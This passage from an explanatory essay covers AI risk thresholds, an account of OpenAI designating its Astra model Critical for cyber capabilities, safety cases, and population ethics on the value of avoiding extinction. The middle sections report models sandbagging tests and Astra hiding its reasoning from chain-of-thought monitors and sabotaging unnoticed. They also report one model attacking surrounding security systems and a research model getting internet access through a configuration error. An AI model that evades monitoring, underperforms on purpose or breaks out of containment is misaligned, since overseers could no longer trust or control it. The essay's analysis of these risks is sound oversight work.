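The tests can underestimate what a model is able to do. OpenAI treats a model's score as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, and Bengio and colleagues warn that testers could miss dangerous capabilities as a result. A model that deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call "sandbagging", could score below a threshold that its abilities exceed.

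### What falls outside the thresholds

OpenAI sets a threshold for a capability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, and the company must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe enough to qualify, impossible to cause in the same way without advanced AI, and either immediate or irreparable.

Together these criteria favour sudden disasters with an identifiable cause. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025 because the risks did not fit the new criteria, and argued that persuasion mostly needs society-wide solutions. That is reasonable, since no safeguard on one model can restore voters' trust in what they read, but it leaves the problem with institutions that may not have a plan for it. The slow, compound disasters that Liu and colleagues call boring apocalypses fit the criteria even less well. If AI made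 governments a little more suspicious of one another and power grids a little more fragile, no test of a single model would reveal the combined danger.

Requiring a capability to be measurable also excludes some of the dangers that matter most in arguments about AI takeover. In 2025 OpenAI classed a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to sandbag, and to deceive the people or programs monitoring it as subjects for research, without thresholds of their own. These abilities still affect some decisions. For example, if a model is at High or Critical in another area and OpenAI finds that it can undermine its safeguards, the company must show that the safeguards would hold anyway.

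### How the law defines the harm

The companies chose these thresholds themselves. Legislators have since written definitions of their own, and the size of the harm varies a great deal.

| Rule | Term | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
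| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | Critical harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| The EU's AI Act | Systemic risk | No figure: significant effects on the EU market, or on health, safety, rights or society as a whole, that can spread at scale |

An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but fall well short of severe harm in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI therefore has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its published framework under the California law and as its public summary under the EU's Code of Practice.

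California also limits how the harm can come about. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The harm must also come from a "single incident". If a model helped a thousand unconnected fraudsters steal $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no one incident would come near the legal figure.

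New York's legislators later amended their act to bring it closer to California's, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law, SB 315, provides for audits from 2028, which California did not require.

The European definition is the broadest. The EU presumes that a model may pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, names four risks that signatories must always assess. Three of them (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control) resemble the American list. The fourth is harmful manipulation, so a European regulator can ask about a danger that OpenAI removed from its own framework.

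None of the figures in the table comes close to extinction, or even to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Lower thresholds make sense because they give people time to react. A model that can help someone kill thousands with a pathogen may soon be able to help kill millions. This reasoning is weaker for a gradual loss of human control, which might not kill anyone at any stage and may not be preceded by a smaller disaster that serves as a warning.

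### The case of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which are unknown to the software's makers, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

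The wording of the announcement put the burden of proof on showing that Astra was safe. Without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything it did as an agent. Several companies had acted on similar doubts in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

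On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the doubts about Astra and to the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which Astra had played no part. The new safety monitoring also required computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about a fifth of the amount needed to run the monitored models.

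It is debatable whether this satisfied OpenAI's own rules. In 2025 OpenAI had written that once a model reached Critical in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August it stopped some work on Astra and let other work continue under the new controls. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and that it was putting suitable safeguards in place. But it had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August it was still promising that update, so the rule was incomplete when OpenAI first needed it.

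OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers during training, so the company built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts also set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both, broke out of the browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the computer, and raised an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine.

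This is far better evidence than a survey of opinions, because people watched the model do these things. OpenAI still had to use judgement to get from two kinds of software to the "many" critical systems in the definition. It leaned towards caution, which seems right, because a rating that was too low would probably have done more harm than one that was too high.

The evidence for the safeguards is more mixed. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed to refuse about one in twelve, although OpenAI has further defences beyond the model's own refusals. In another test, OpenAI let models attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

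When the release began on 3 September, OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for people who defend computer systems to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that ordinary users might have legitimate work interrupted by mistake, including work unrelated to security. On the same day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out while it works, and Astra was less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI pointed out that these findings came largely from such adversarial tests. It also said that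 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, but the company was still relying partly on monitoring that had become less effective.

In another incident, on 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

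The threshold changed what OpenAI did, at some expense to the company. But OpenAI had not designated the models that attacked Hugging Face as Critical. Developers use a capability threshold to identify models that could do great damage, and a less capable model can still do damage if the people running it fail to contain it.

### Arguments that a system is safe enough

Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but a low score does not show that it is safe. Engineers in other industries deal with a similar problem by writing a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them as one way for AI developers to explain why their systems do not pose unacceptable risk.

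A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, is examining four such claims at OpenAI. They would together support the conclusion that models are not working secretly against their developers:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting human control.
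2. Demanding tests do not provoke them into subversion.
3. They have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If they were reasoning about subversion, people could detect it.

Writing the argument out like this shows how much depends on the last claim. If people could not detect such reasoning, the absence of any recorded attempt would be weak evidence for the third claim, and a model might also pass the tests by hiding what it was doing. OpenAI's own findings about Astra's chain of thought are therefore a problem for more than one part of the argument. This would be much less obvious from a table of test results.

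In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody designed. Nobody can calculate when a model will deceive its monitors the way an engineer can calculate the load that will break a wing.

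Even established industries sometimes get safety cases badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, so they treated the work largely as paperwork. AI developers could easily do the same, especially if a product launch depends on the conclusion, so a safety case is more useful if its readers are free to reject it.

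A safety case still requires a judgment about probability. "Acceptably safe" means that the remaining risk is small enough to accept, and two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether it is. But they can then argue about a particular weak claim, which is easier to investigate than the overall chance of doom.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Developers also have to decide what to do if they cannot make a convincing case. An early comparison of three company policies, the research organisation METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic had promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

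Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It relies instead on published safety goals and reports on the risks from its models.

The argument for the change is that if only the most careful developer pauses, less careful ones will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Publishing the risks might then do more good than pausing alone. But Anthropic removed its promise to pause when competitors were close behind, which is when such a promise matters most, because the company is most tempted to continue.

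OpenAI's framework contains a narrower exception, under which OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The exception has some logic, because if anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a second company prevents little harm by refusing to explain it. But the rule also makes the strength of OpenAI's safeguards depend on what its least careful competitor does.

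The texts were a poor guide to what the companies did in 2026. OpenAI stopped training its best models in September without knowing whether its competitors had comparable standards. Anthropic had given up its pledge but still delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. It said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

### Who sets, tests and moves the thresholds

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Some of the people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release are therefore also responsible for the company's commercial success. A nuclear plant operator, by contrast, has to satisfy a regulator that doesn't profit from the plant.

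The new laws only partly change this. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies define their own risk levels and the criteria for accepting risk. Large developers in California must publish their thresholds and follow their published frameworks. If they change a framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These duties make it harder for a company to abandon a safeguard quietly, but it can still abandon one if it explains why.

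Outsiders have gained some access to the testing. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. The four are Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, on terms that the blogger thezvi sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may explain how such limits affect its conclusions. The blogger welcomes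 the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

Courts may also influence how AI risk is managed. On the day OpenAI signed these agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. He also wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes as risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.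 Bonta's claims are allegations, but if he wins, a judge could require better safeguards without anyone showing that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that the whole industry share limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grew. A careful company would then no longer lose ground to a careless one, which was the problem behind both Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's exception.

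The proposal depends on a measure that everyone can trust. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and combining it with other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can build a weapon or deceive its monitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman say that society should decide how far AI may surpass people, but they do not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

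## Does the case depend on counting people who may never exist?

Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". If only the number of deaths mattered, he would be wrong, because with about eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill only 80 million more.

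Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would agree because of all the happiness that later generations would have had. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares more about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, but its members would agree because they expect the highest achievements of these kinds to come in future centuries. Only the utilitarians need to count the people who would have lived. But the calculations that make tiny reductions in risk look so valuable, from Bostrom's to those of Greaves and MacAskill, also count these people, so they depend on whether additional people make the world better.

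### Adding lives

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's lifetime well-being. If w is a person's well-being, with zero marking the point below which a life is not worth living, then for n people

value = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Each additional happy person adds as much value as the one before, however many people already exist. A long future full of good lives is therefore worth far more than the lives of everyone alive today.

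The same feature leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total well-being of one trillion. Two trillion people with a well-being of 1 each have a total of two trillion, so on the total view their world is better, although their lives are barely worth living. Parfit later pictured such people as never suffering but having only "muzak and potatoes".

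In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, a survey of theories of value, Mogensen (2023) shows how the choice between these two populations could matter to the question of extinction, even though nobody facing a nuclear war has to make it. Human beings displace wild animals, and the numbers of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28 per cent over about forty years. If most wild animals have lives that are barely worth living, people who weigh human survival against a planet with many more animals face a similar choice, and the planet with more animals might be better on the total view. Mogensen does not seriously try to calculate whether it would be.

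People can avoid the repugnant conclusion by ranking outcomes by average well-being instead. Parfit objected that the case for having a child would then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because a happy child could still lower the average of all lives ever lived. The average view could also favour extinction if future people would live well, but slightly less well than people have so far.

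Another option is to set a critical level above zero and count each life's well-being relative to it. With a critical level of 5, a life at 3 counts as minus 2, although the person living it is glad to be alive. Parfit considered a milder version in which lives worth living add nothing if they fall below some level. Suppose that for every future person who suffers terribly, ten billion have good lives just below that level. On this view it would be better if none of these people ever existed, because only the suffering counts. Parfit had not found a theory that avoided every result of this kind. The repugnant conclusion is therefore not enough to refute the total view, but anyone who multiplies a small probability by 10¹⁴ future lives relies on a disputed premise.

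### Lives that nobody misses

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who are never born don't miss anything, so their absence harms no one. Many people share the intuition of neutrality, that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. A couple who could have a happy child, for instance, do nothing wrong by deciding not to.

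Most people feel differently about creating a child who would have nothing but pain than about creating a happy one. The asymmetry is the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a happy one doesn't make it better.

A small example shows what these views imply about extinction. Two people are alive, each with 40 units of well-being ahead of them. If humanity continues, three more people will live, two of them happy (60 each) and one miserable (−20). Humanity could end if both people die painlessly today, or if they live out their lives without having children. Assume for now that they don't mind being the last. The figures below show how much worse each ending is than survival. A negative figure means the ending is better.

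| View | Everyone dies today | Nobody has children |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 180 | 100 |
| Total view with a critical level of 30 | 90 | 10 |
| Person-affecting view | 80 | 0 |
| Asymmetry, with gains and losses simply added | 60 | −20 |

All four views count the sudden deaths as a serious loss, but they disagree about a childless ending. The −20 reflects an argument by the philosopher Nils Holtug. Among the billions of people yet to be born, some will surely be miserable. If their misery is a reason not to create them, but the happiness of the others is no reason to create those others, it would be better to stop having children.

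Mogensen rejects this argument because it assumes that a change with one bad effect and otherwise only neutral ones must be bad overall. The philosopher John Broome gives people who accept neutrality a separate reason to deny that. Suppose Ana lives alone with a well-being of 5.

1. Adding Ben with a well-being of 1, while Ana stays at 5, is neutral, so it doesn't make the world worse.
2. It would be better still if Ana and Ben each had 4. The same two people would exist, with a higher total, and neither would be worse off than the other.
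3. A world where both have 4 therefore can't be worse than the one where Ana lives alone with 5.

Yet Ana has lost a unit, and the only other change is that Ben was added, which is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can swallow up a loss. He thinks this is a reason to give up neutrality, while others would rather accept the odd result. If we accept it, the happy lives in Holtug's future could swallow up the misery in the other lives, and the asymmetry would no longer imply that humanity should die out.

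But greedy neutrality can also cancel out benefits. Suppose Ben's arrival raises Ana's well-being from 5 to 6, while Ben has 1, a life still worth living. It would be better if both had 5, but neutrality implies that even this is no better than Ana living alone with 5. So the outcome in which Ana has 6 and Ben has 1 is no better than Ana living alone with 5 either. Someone who accepts neutrality therefore can't just list other good things about human survival and conclude that survival is better overall.

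The philosopher David Benatar goes further and argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses it. But he accepts that a life of mild pleasure without any pain would be no worse than never existing. Mogensen compares a life of this kind, with a well-being of 1 in each of two periods, to a life with 5 in the first period and −1 in the second. The second life seems better than the first, so it can't be worse than never existing, even though it contains some pain. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever worth suffering for the sake of greater happiness at another time.

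### Reasons that need no added lives

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes "equivalence" views from "further-loss" views. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for example through violent deaths. On a further-loss view, it is also bad because of what would be missing afterward. People can hold either view without treating additional happy lives as valuable.

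The deaths of people alive today are alone a powerful reason to reduce extinction risk. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that most people would consider the premature deaths of everyone then alive, 7.6 billion people, a considerable harm. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of sudden extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves eight million of them in expectation. Shulman and Thornley argue for government spending in much the same way. On the total view, if 10¹⁴ lives are still to come, the same reduction is worth a hundred billion lives, 12,500 times as much.

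This difference affects what people may reasonably give up for safety. If only the living count, a patient who dies waiting for a cure matters as much as a victim of the catastrophe, and the interests of future generations can't justify a long delay. Extinction also loses its special status, because a war that kills 99 per cent of people is 99 per cent as bad as one that kills everyone.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) questions whether the last people alive would be indifferent to having no successors. In *The Afterlife*, he uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He imagines someone who will live a full life but knows that an asteroid will destroy humanity soon afterwards. In another version, nobody dies early, but people can no longer have children. Scheffler expects that learning of either future would cause dread and make much of what people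 do seem pointless. Someone looking for a cancer treatment that might take fifty years to develop would have little reason to continue. In a passage that appears in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that in one respect people care more about humanity's survival than their own. They can go on valuing things while knowing they will die, but would find this much harder if humanity were about to disappear.

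This is a prediction about how people would feel, and some might grieve for humanity without finding their own lives any less worthwhile. People also already know that humanity will end someday, and few give up their work because of it. They seem to need some generations after their own, but not a billion years of them. Their children will need successors too, so no generation would be a good one to end with. But a trillion more people in the distant future wouldn't make today's cancer research any more worthwhile, so this reason doesn't get stronger as the future gets larger.

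The philosopher Handfield, who asks how humanity should end, thinks the main reasons to delay extinction come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening extinction. Humanity's descendants might then face a tragic conflict between what they owe to one another and what would be best overall.

Humanity might also be worth preserving for its own sake. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts this idea with the view that people should maximise the number of happy lives. He thinks humanity is valuable because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that anyone who recognises this value has reason to want humanity to continue. People similarly want to preserve a great painting even if someone could replace it with two good ones. Frick's view explains why many people want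 humanity to last but hardly anyone wants the largest population the Earth can support. It also implies a real difference between Parfit's two wars, since humanity survives only the first.

Mogensen thinks philosophers have overstated this case. Greedy neutrality could cancel out the value of preserving humanity, just as it cancelled out Ana's gain. Humanity may also be a poor candidate for preservation. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy" if humankind ended. That seems too harsh, because the victims were human too and did nothing to lose their worth. Mogensen's other example is harder to answer. Over the past 500 years, human activity has caused mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians to die out at least as fast as in the five great mass extinctions. If people should preserve valuable things for their own sake, they should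 probably preserve other species too, and humanity is the main threat to them. *‘Humanity’* raises the further difficulty that many conceptions of humanity already include reasons to value it.

Parfit's second group, who care most about great achievements, also face a problem, because more achievement may not always be better even if more happiness is. Mogensen suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped making films in 1980, after *The Godfather* and *Apocalypse Now*. If the average level of achievement matters, a long and comfortable decline could make human history worse. If only the greatest achievements matter, as Parfit seems to assume, a longer future gives people more chances to produce one, but they still have to surpass what others have already done.

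Mogensen's survey suggests a rough ranking of how strongly these views support reducing extinction risk. The total view gives it by far the highest priority, because the loss grows in proportion to the number of good lives that extinction prevents. A critical level lowers the priority and can reverse it if most future lives are mediocre. Frick's view and Parfit's ideal of achievement can both make extinction worse than other disasters, but neither multiplies the loss by 10¹⁴. Scheffler's point adds to the case based on the interests of living people, which already gives high priority to preventing any very large catastrophe.

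Suppose someone who rejects the total view still thinks humanity's survival is worth a hundred times the lives of everyone now alive, or 800 billion lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would then be worth 8,000 lives. Bostrom's cautious calculation valued the same cut at a hundred million lives. A person can therefore care deeply about extinction without accepting that a reduction in risk too small to notice outweighs almost everything else.

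### Would the survivors rebuild?

Parfit's comparison also depends on the factual premise that the survivors of a war that killed 99 per cent of people would eventually rebuild the population. If the total view is correct, and only a fraction f of the future lives that peace would have brought are lived after this war, then the war destroys 1 − f of the future's value. Killing the survivors as well would destroy the remaining f. The second loss is greater than the first only if f is more than a half. If the 80 million survivors never increased, while a peaceful world would have stayed at eight billion, f would be 0.01. Nearly all of the loss would then come from the first war, and even a utilitarian should agree with most people rather than with Parfit.

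In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) grant the total view and examine this premise. They argue that preventing extinction deserves special priority only if two further claims are true.

1. The population recovers from any change short of extinction. Lesser catastrophes then have no lasting effect on its size, but neither does ordinary life-saving, such as preventing malaria.
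2. Saving lives is the cheapest way to raise the long-run population, rather than, for example, protecting natural resources.

In a later summary, Alexandrie and Eden say that the argument holds even if recovery is only partial. But the less complete the recovery, the smaller the advantage of preventing extinction.

They compare risks by dividing the percentage of all present and future lives that would be lost in a catastrophe by the percentage of the present population it would kill. For extinction, the ratio is 100 ÷ 100, or 1. For a disaster that killed half the population but led to the loss of only 1 per cent of all lives, the ratio would be 0.02.

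The ratio measures value for money if governments already divide their spending so that another dollar saves the same number of present lives whichever risk it goes to. Extinction kills twice as many people as a disaster that kills half the population, so a dollar spent on preventing the lesser disaster must reduce its probability by twice as much. If losing half the population also meant losing half the future, a dollar spent on either risk would do equal good in the long run.

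Standard population models give different answers about recovery.

| Model | What limits births | Long-run result if half the population dies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social determinants | Beliefs about the right family size | Stays at half | 1 |
| Malthusian | Scarce natural resources | Recovers | Below 1 |
| Barro-Becker | Income and the cost of parents' time | Falls below half | Above 1 |

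In the Malthusian model, survivors have more land and other resources per person, so they can afford more children until the population reaches its old limit. The Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use to study modern birth rates, has no such limit. Fewer workers share the same machines and buildings, so wages rise, as they seem to have done after the Black Death. Higher incomes make children easier to afford, but parents also lose more pay when they take time off work to raise them. With Alexandrie and Eden's figures, the population partly recovers from an initial loss below about 13 per cent, but a larger loss grows over time. They warn that their results support only the conclusion that reducing some lesser risks could be better value than reducing the risk of extinction.

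Their more robust example is a nuclear war that kills half the population and destroys half of all factories, machines and buildings. Each survivor has as much equipment as before, so in standard models wages and family sizes don't change. The population stays at half of what it would otherwise have been, and the ratio is 1. A pandemic that killed as many people but left the buildings standing could have a very different long-run effect.

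The same reasoning applies to saving lives. A bednet programme saves a life for about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. At $45,000 per life, $100 saves about 0.0022 lives. If this raises the population permanently and in proportion, and 10²⁴ people are still to come, the long-run gain is

0.0022 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10⁹) = 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives

This is about a thousand times what Greaves and MacAskill expect from spending $100 on pandemic prevention. Alexandrie and Eden do not compare it with AI safety, for which Greaves and MacAskill's figure is one trillion, nearly four times as high. But if social norms alone determined family size, the $40,000 would be unnecessary. The figure for bednets alone would then be 2.5 trillion lives, higher than the figure for AI safety.

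Alexandrie and Eden don't expect anyone to take these figures literally. Their calculation requires today's pattern of births to hold indefinitely, even if people later reproduce by cloning or copy minds onto computers. Parents may also have fewer children when they expect more of them to survive, which would cancel part of the bednets' effect.

A temporary loss matters much less. Suppose humanity lasts a million years, and a war halves the population for 10,000 of them before numbers fully recover. The war reduces the number of future lives by 0.5 per cent, so its ratio is 0.01 and preventing extinction is a hundred times better value. Even an extremely slow recovery can therefore support Parfit's view.

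The Malthusian model fits recent history badly, since birth rates have fallen as people have grown richer and are now below replacement in many countries. It might fit the distant future better. People who want large families may pass that preference on to more descendants, or AI may expand the economy until energy or land runs short. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that such futures could contain most of the value. This is a problem for their bednet calculation, because a future with 10²⁴ people is probably one in which the population has grown to fill the available space and resources, and a life saved today would then make little difference to its final size.

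They reply that preventing extinction still might not be uniquely valuable in a Malthusian world. If farmland limits the population, permanently losing a tenth of the farmland could permanently lower the population by a tenth. If people eventually spread between galaxies, each year of delay puts about 0.00000002 per cent of the reachable universe out of reach. Earlier researchers generally found that preventing extinction was much better value than speeding up this expansion.

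Their ratio also depends on how well governments already spend money. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments neglect catastrophic risks even if only their own citizens' interests count. If the neglect is worst for the most extreme risks, a donor might still find unusually cheap ways to prevent extinction. Protection against different sizes of disaster is also hard to buy separately, since the same wastewater monitoring that detects an outbreak capable of killing a third of humanity could detect one capable of killing everyone.

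## Who is the "humanity" that is to be protected?

Writers on existential risk usually treat humanity as a single subject with one future to lose. But people differ greatly in how much danger they face, how much of it they cause and how much say they have in reducing it. A programme to protect humanity might therefore serve some people far better than others.

Critics who raise this problem often start from Foucault's idea of biopolitics, a kind of power that manages the births, deaths, health and survival of populations. Foucault published only about ten pages on it in his lifetime. In *The Power to Kill Life Itself* (2025), Zimmer points out that Foucault introduced the theory in 1976, the same year he first spoke publicly about nuclear weapons, and argues that he had trouble with the theory because of them.

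### The power to kill life itself

Foucault distinguished biopolitics from sovereign power and discipline. A king exercises sovereign power when he taxes people, executes them or sends them to war. This power works by taking things from people, including their lives. Discipline trains and corrects individuals in places such as schools, barracks and factories. Biopolitics manages whole populations rather than particular individuals, as when a health ministry vaccinates children to lower infant mortality.

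Governments that took charge of a population's survival still killed other populations in its name, and Foucault wrote that "massacres have become vital". The first atomic bombs suited this kind of war. In October 1947 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff said they needed about 400 bombs as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki, which would give them the capacity for "killing a nation".

The hydrogen bomb was different because a war fought with it might kill everyone. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, exploded with almost three times the expected force, and fallout later turned up in milk and baby teeth on the other side of the planet. By the time Foucault mentioned "atomic power" in a lecture in March 1976, the world's arsenals held about 50,000 weapons. Sovereigns had always been able to kill millions, he said, but this was "the power to kill life itself",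 and it led to a paradox. He stated only part of it, and Zimmer completes the reasoning:

1. A sovereign's power rests in the last resort on the right to kill.
2. Since the nineteenth century, governments have also claimed power as the guarantors of their population's life.
3. A government that used all its hydrogen bombs would destroy the life it guarantees, and itself too.
4. A government that can never use them has given up the unrestrained violence that made it sovereign.

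Zimmer infers that hydrogen bombs made the traditional idea of sovereignty obsolete. This seems too strong, since nuclear-armed states still collect taxes and fight conventional wars, and he also says that the new power changed the older kinds without ending them. The RAND team's conclusion that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors also weakens the literal version of the paradox. But a government can defeat its own purpose without causing extinction. If it launched all its nuclear weapons and a tenth of its citizens survived the retaliation, it would still have failed to guarantee its citizens' lives.

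Foucault also worried about biological research. In 1974, a year after researchers first combined genetic material from different organisms in a living cell, he warned an audience in Rio de Janeiro that someone might create an "absolute biological weapon" for which there was no defence. Here the danger comes from the effort to improve life, since a laboratory that alters viruses to prevent disease could release one that nobody can control.

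Foucault distrusted anyone who claimed to speak for all mankind. He preferred what he called specific intellectuals, who speak about institutions they know at first hand, as he did about prisons. But in a June 1976 interview he placed atomic scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer between the two. Their authority came from specialised knowledge, but they could also speak about something that concerned everyone, because the bomb threatened all humankind.

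Zimmer explains this by distinguishing two kinds of universal claim. Foucault never stopped attacking the first kind, which rests on a supposedly timeless human nature. The second rests on something that has come to affect everyone. Nobody could have wiped out the species when Foucault was born in 1926, but by 1976 a few governments perhaps could. A person can therefore talk about humankind as a whole without assuming that all people are alike or want the same things. Zimmer adds AI researchers to the list of experts whose work might now affect everyone in this way.

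He also suggests that the bomb led Foucault to drop biopolitics soon afterwards. The timing fits, since Foucault called sovereignty an essential component of power in modern society in January 1976 but was complaining by June that political theorists were obsessed with it. But Zimmer knows of only three occasions when Foucault addressed nuclear weapons, and he admits that his explanation is speculative. Other scholars think Foucault simply continued the same research under the name "governmentality". The distinction between the two kinds of universal claim is useful whichever explanation is right.

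### From the population to the species

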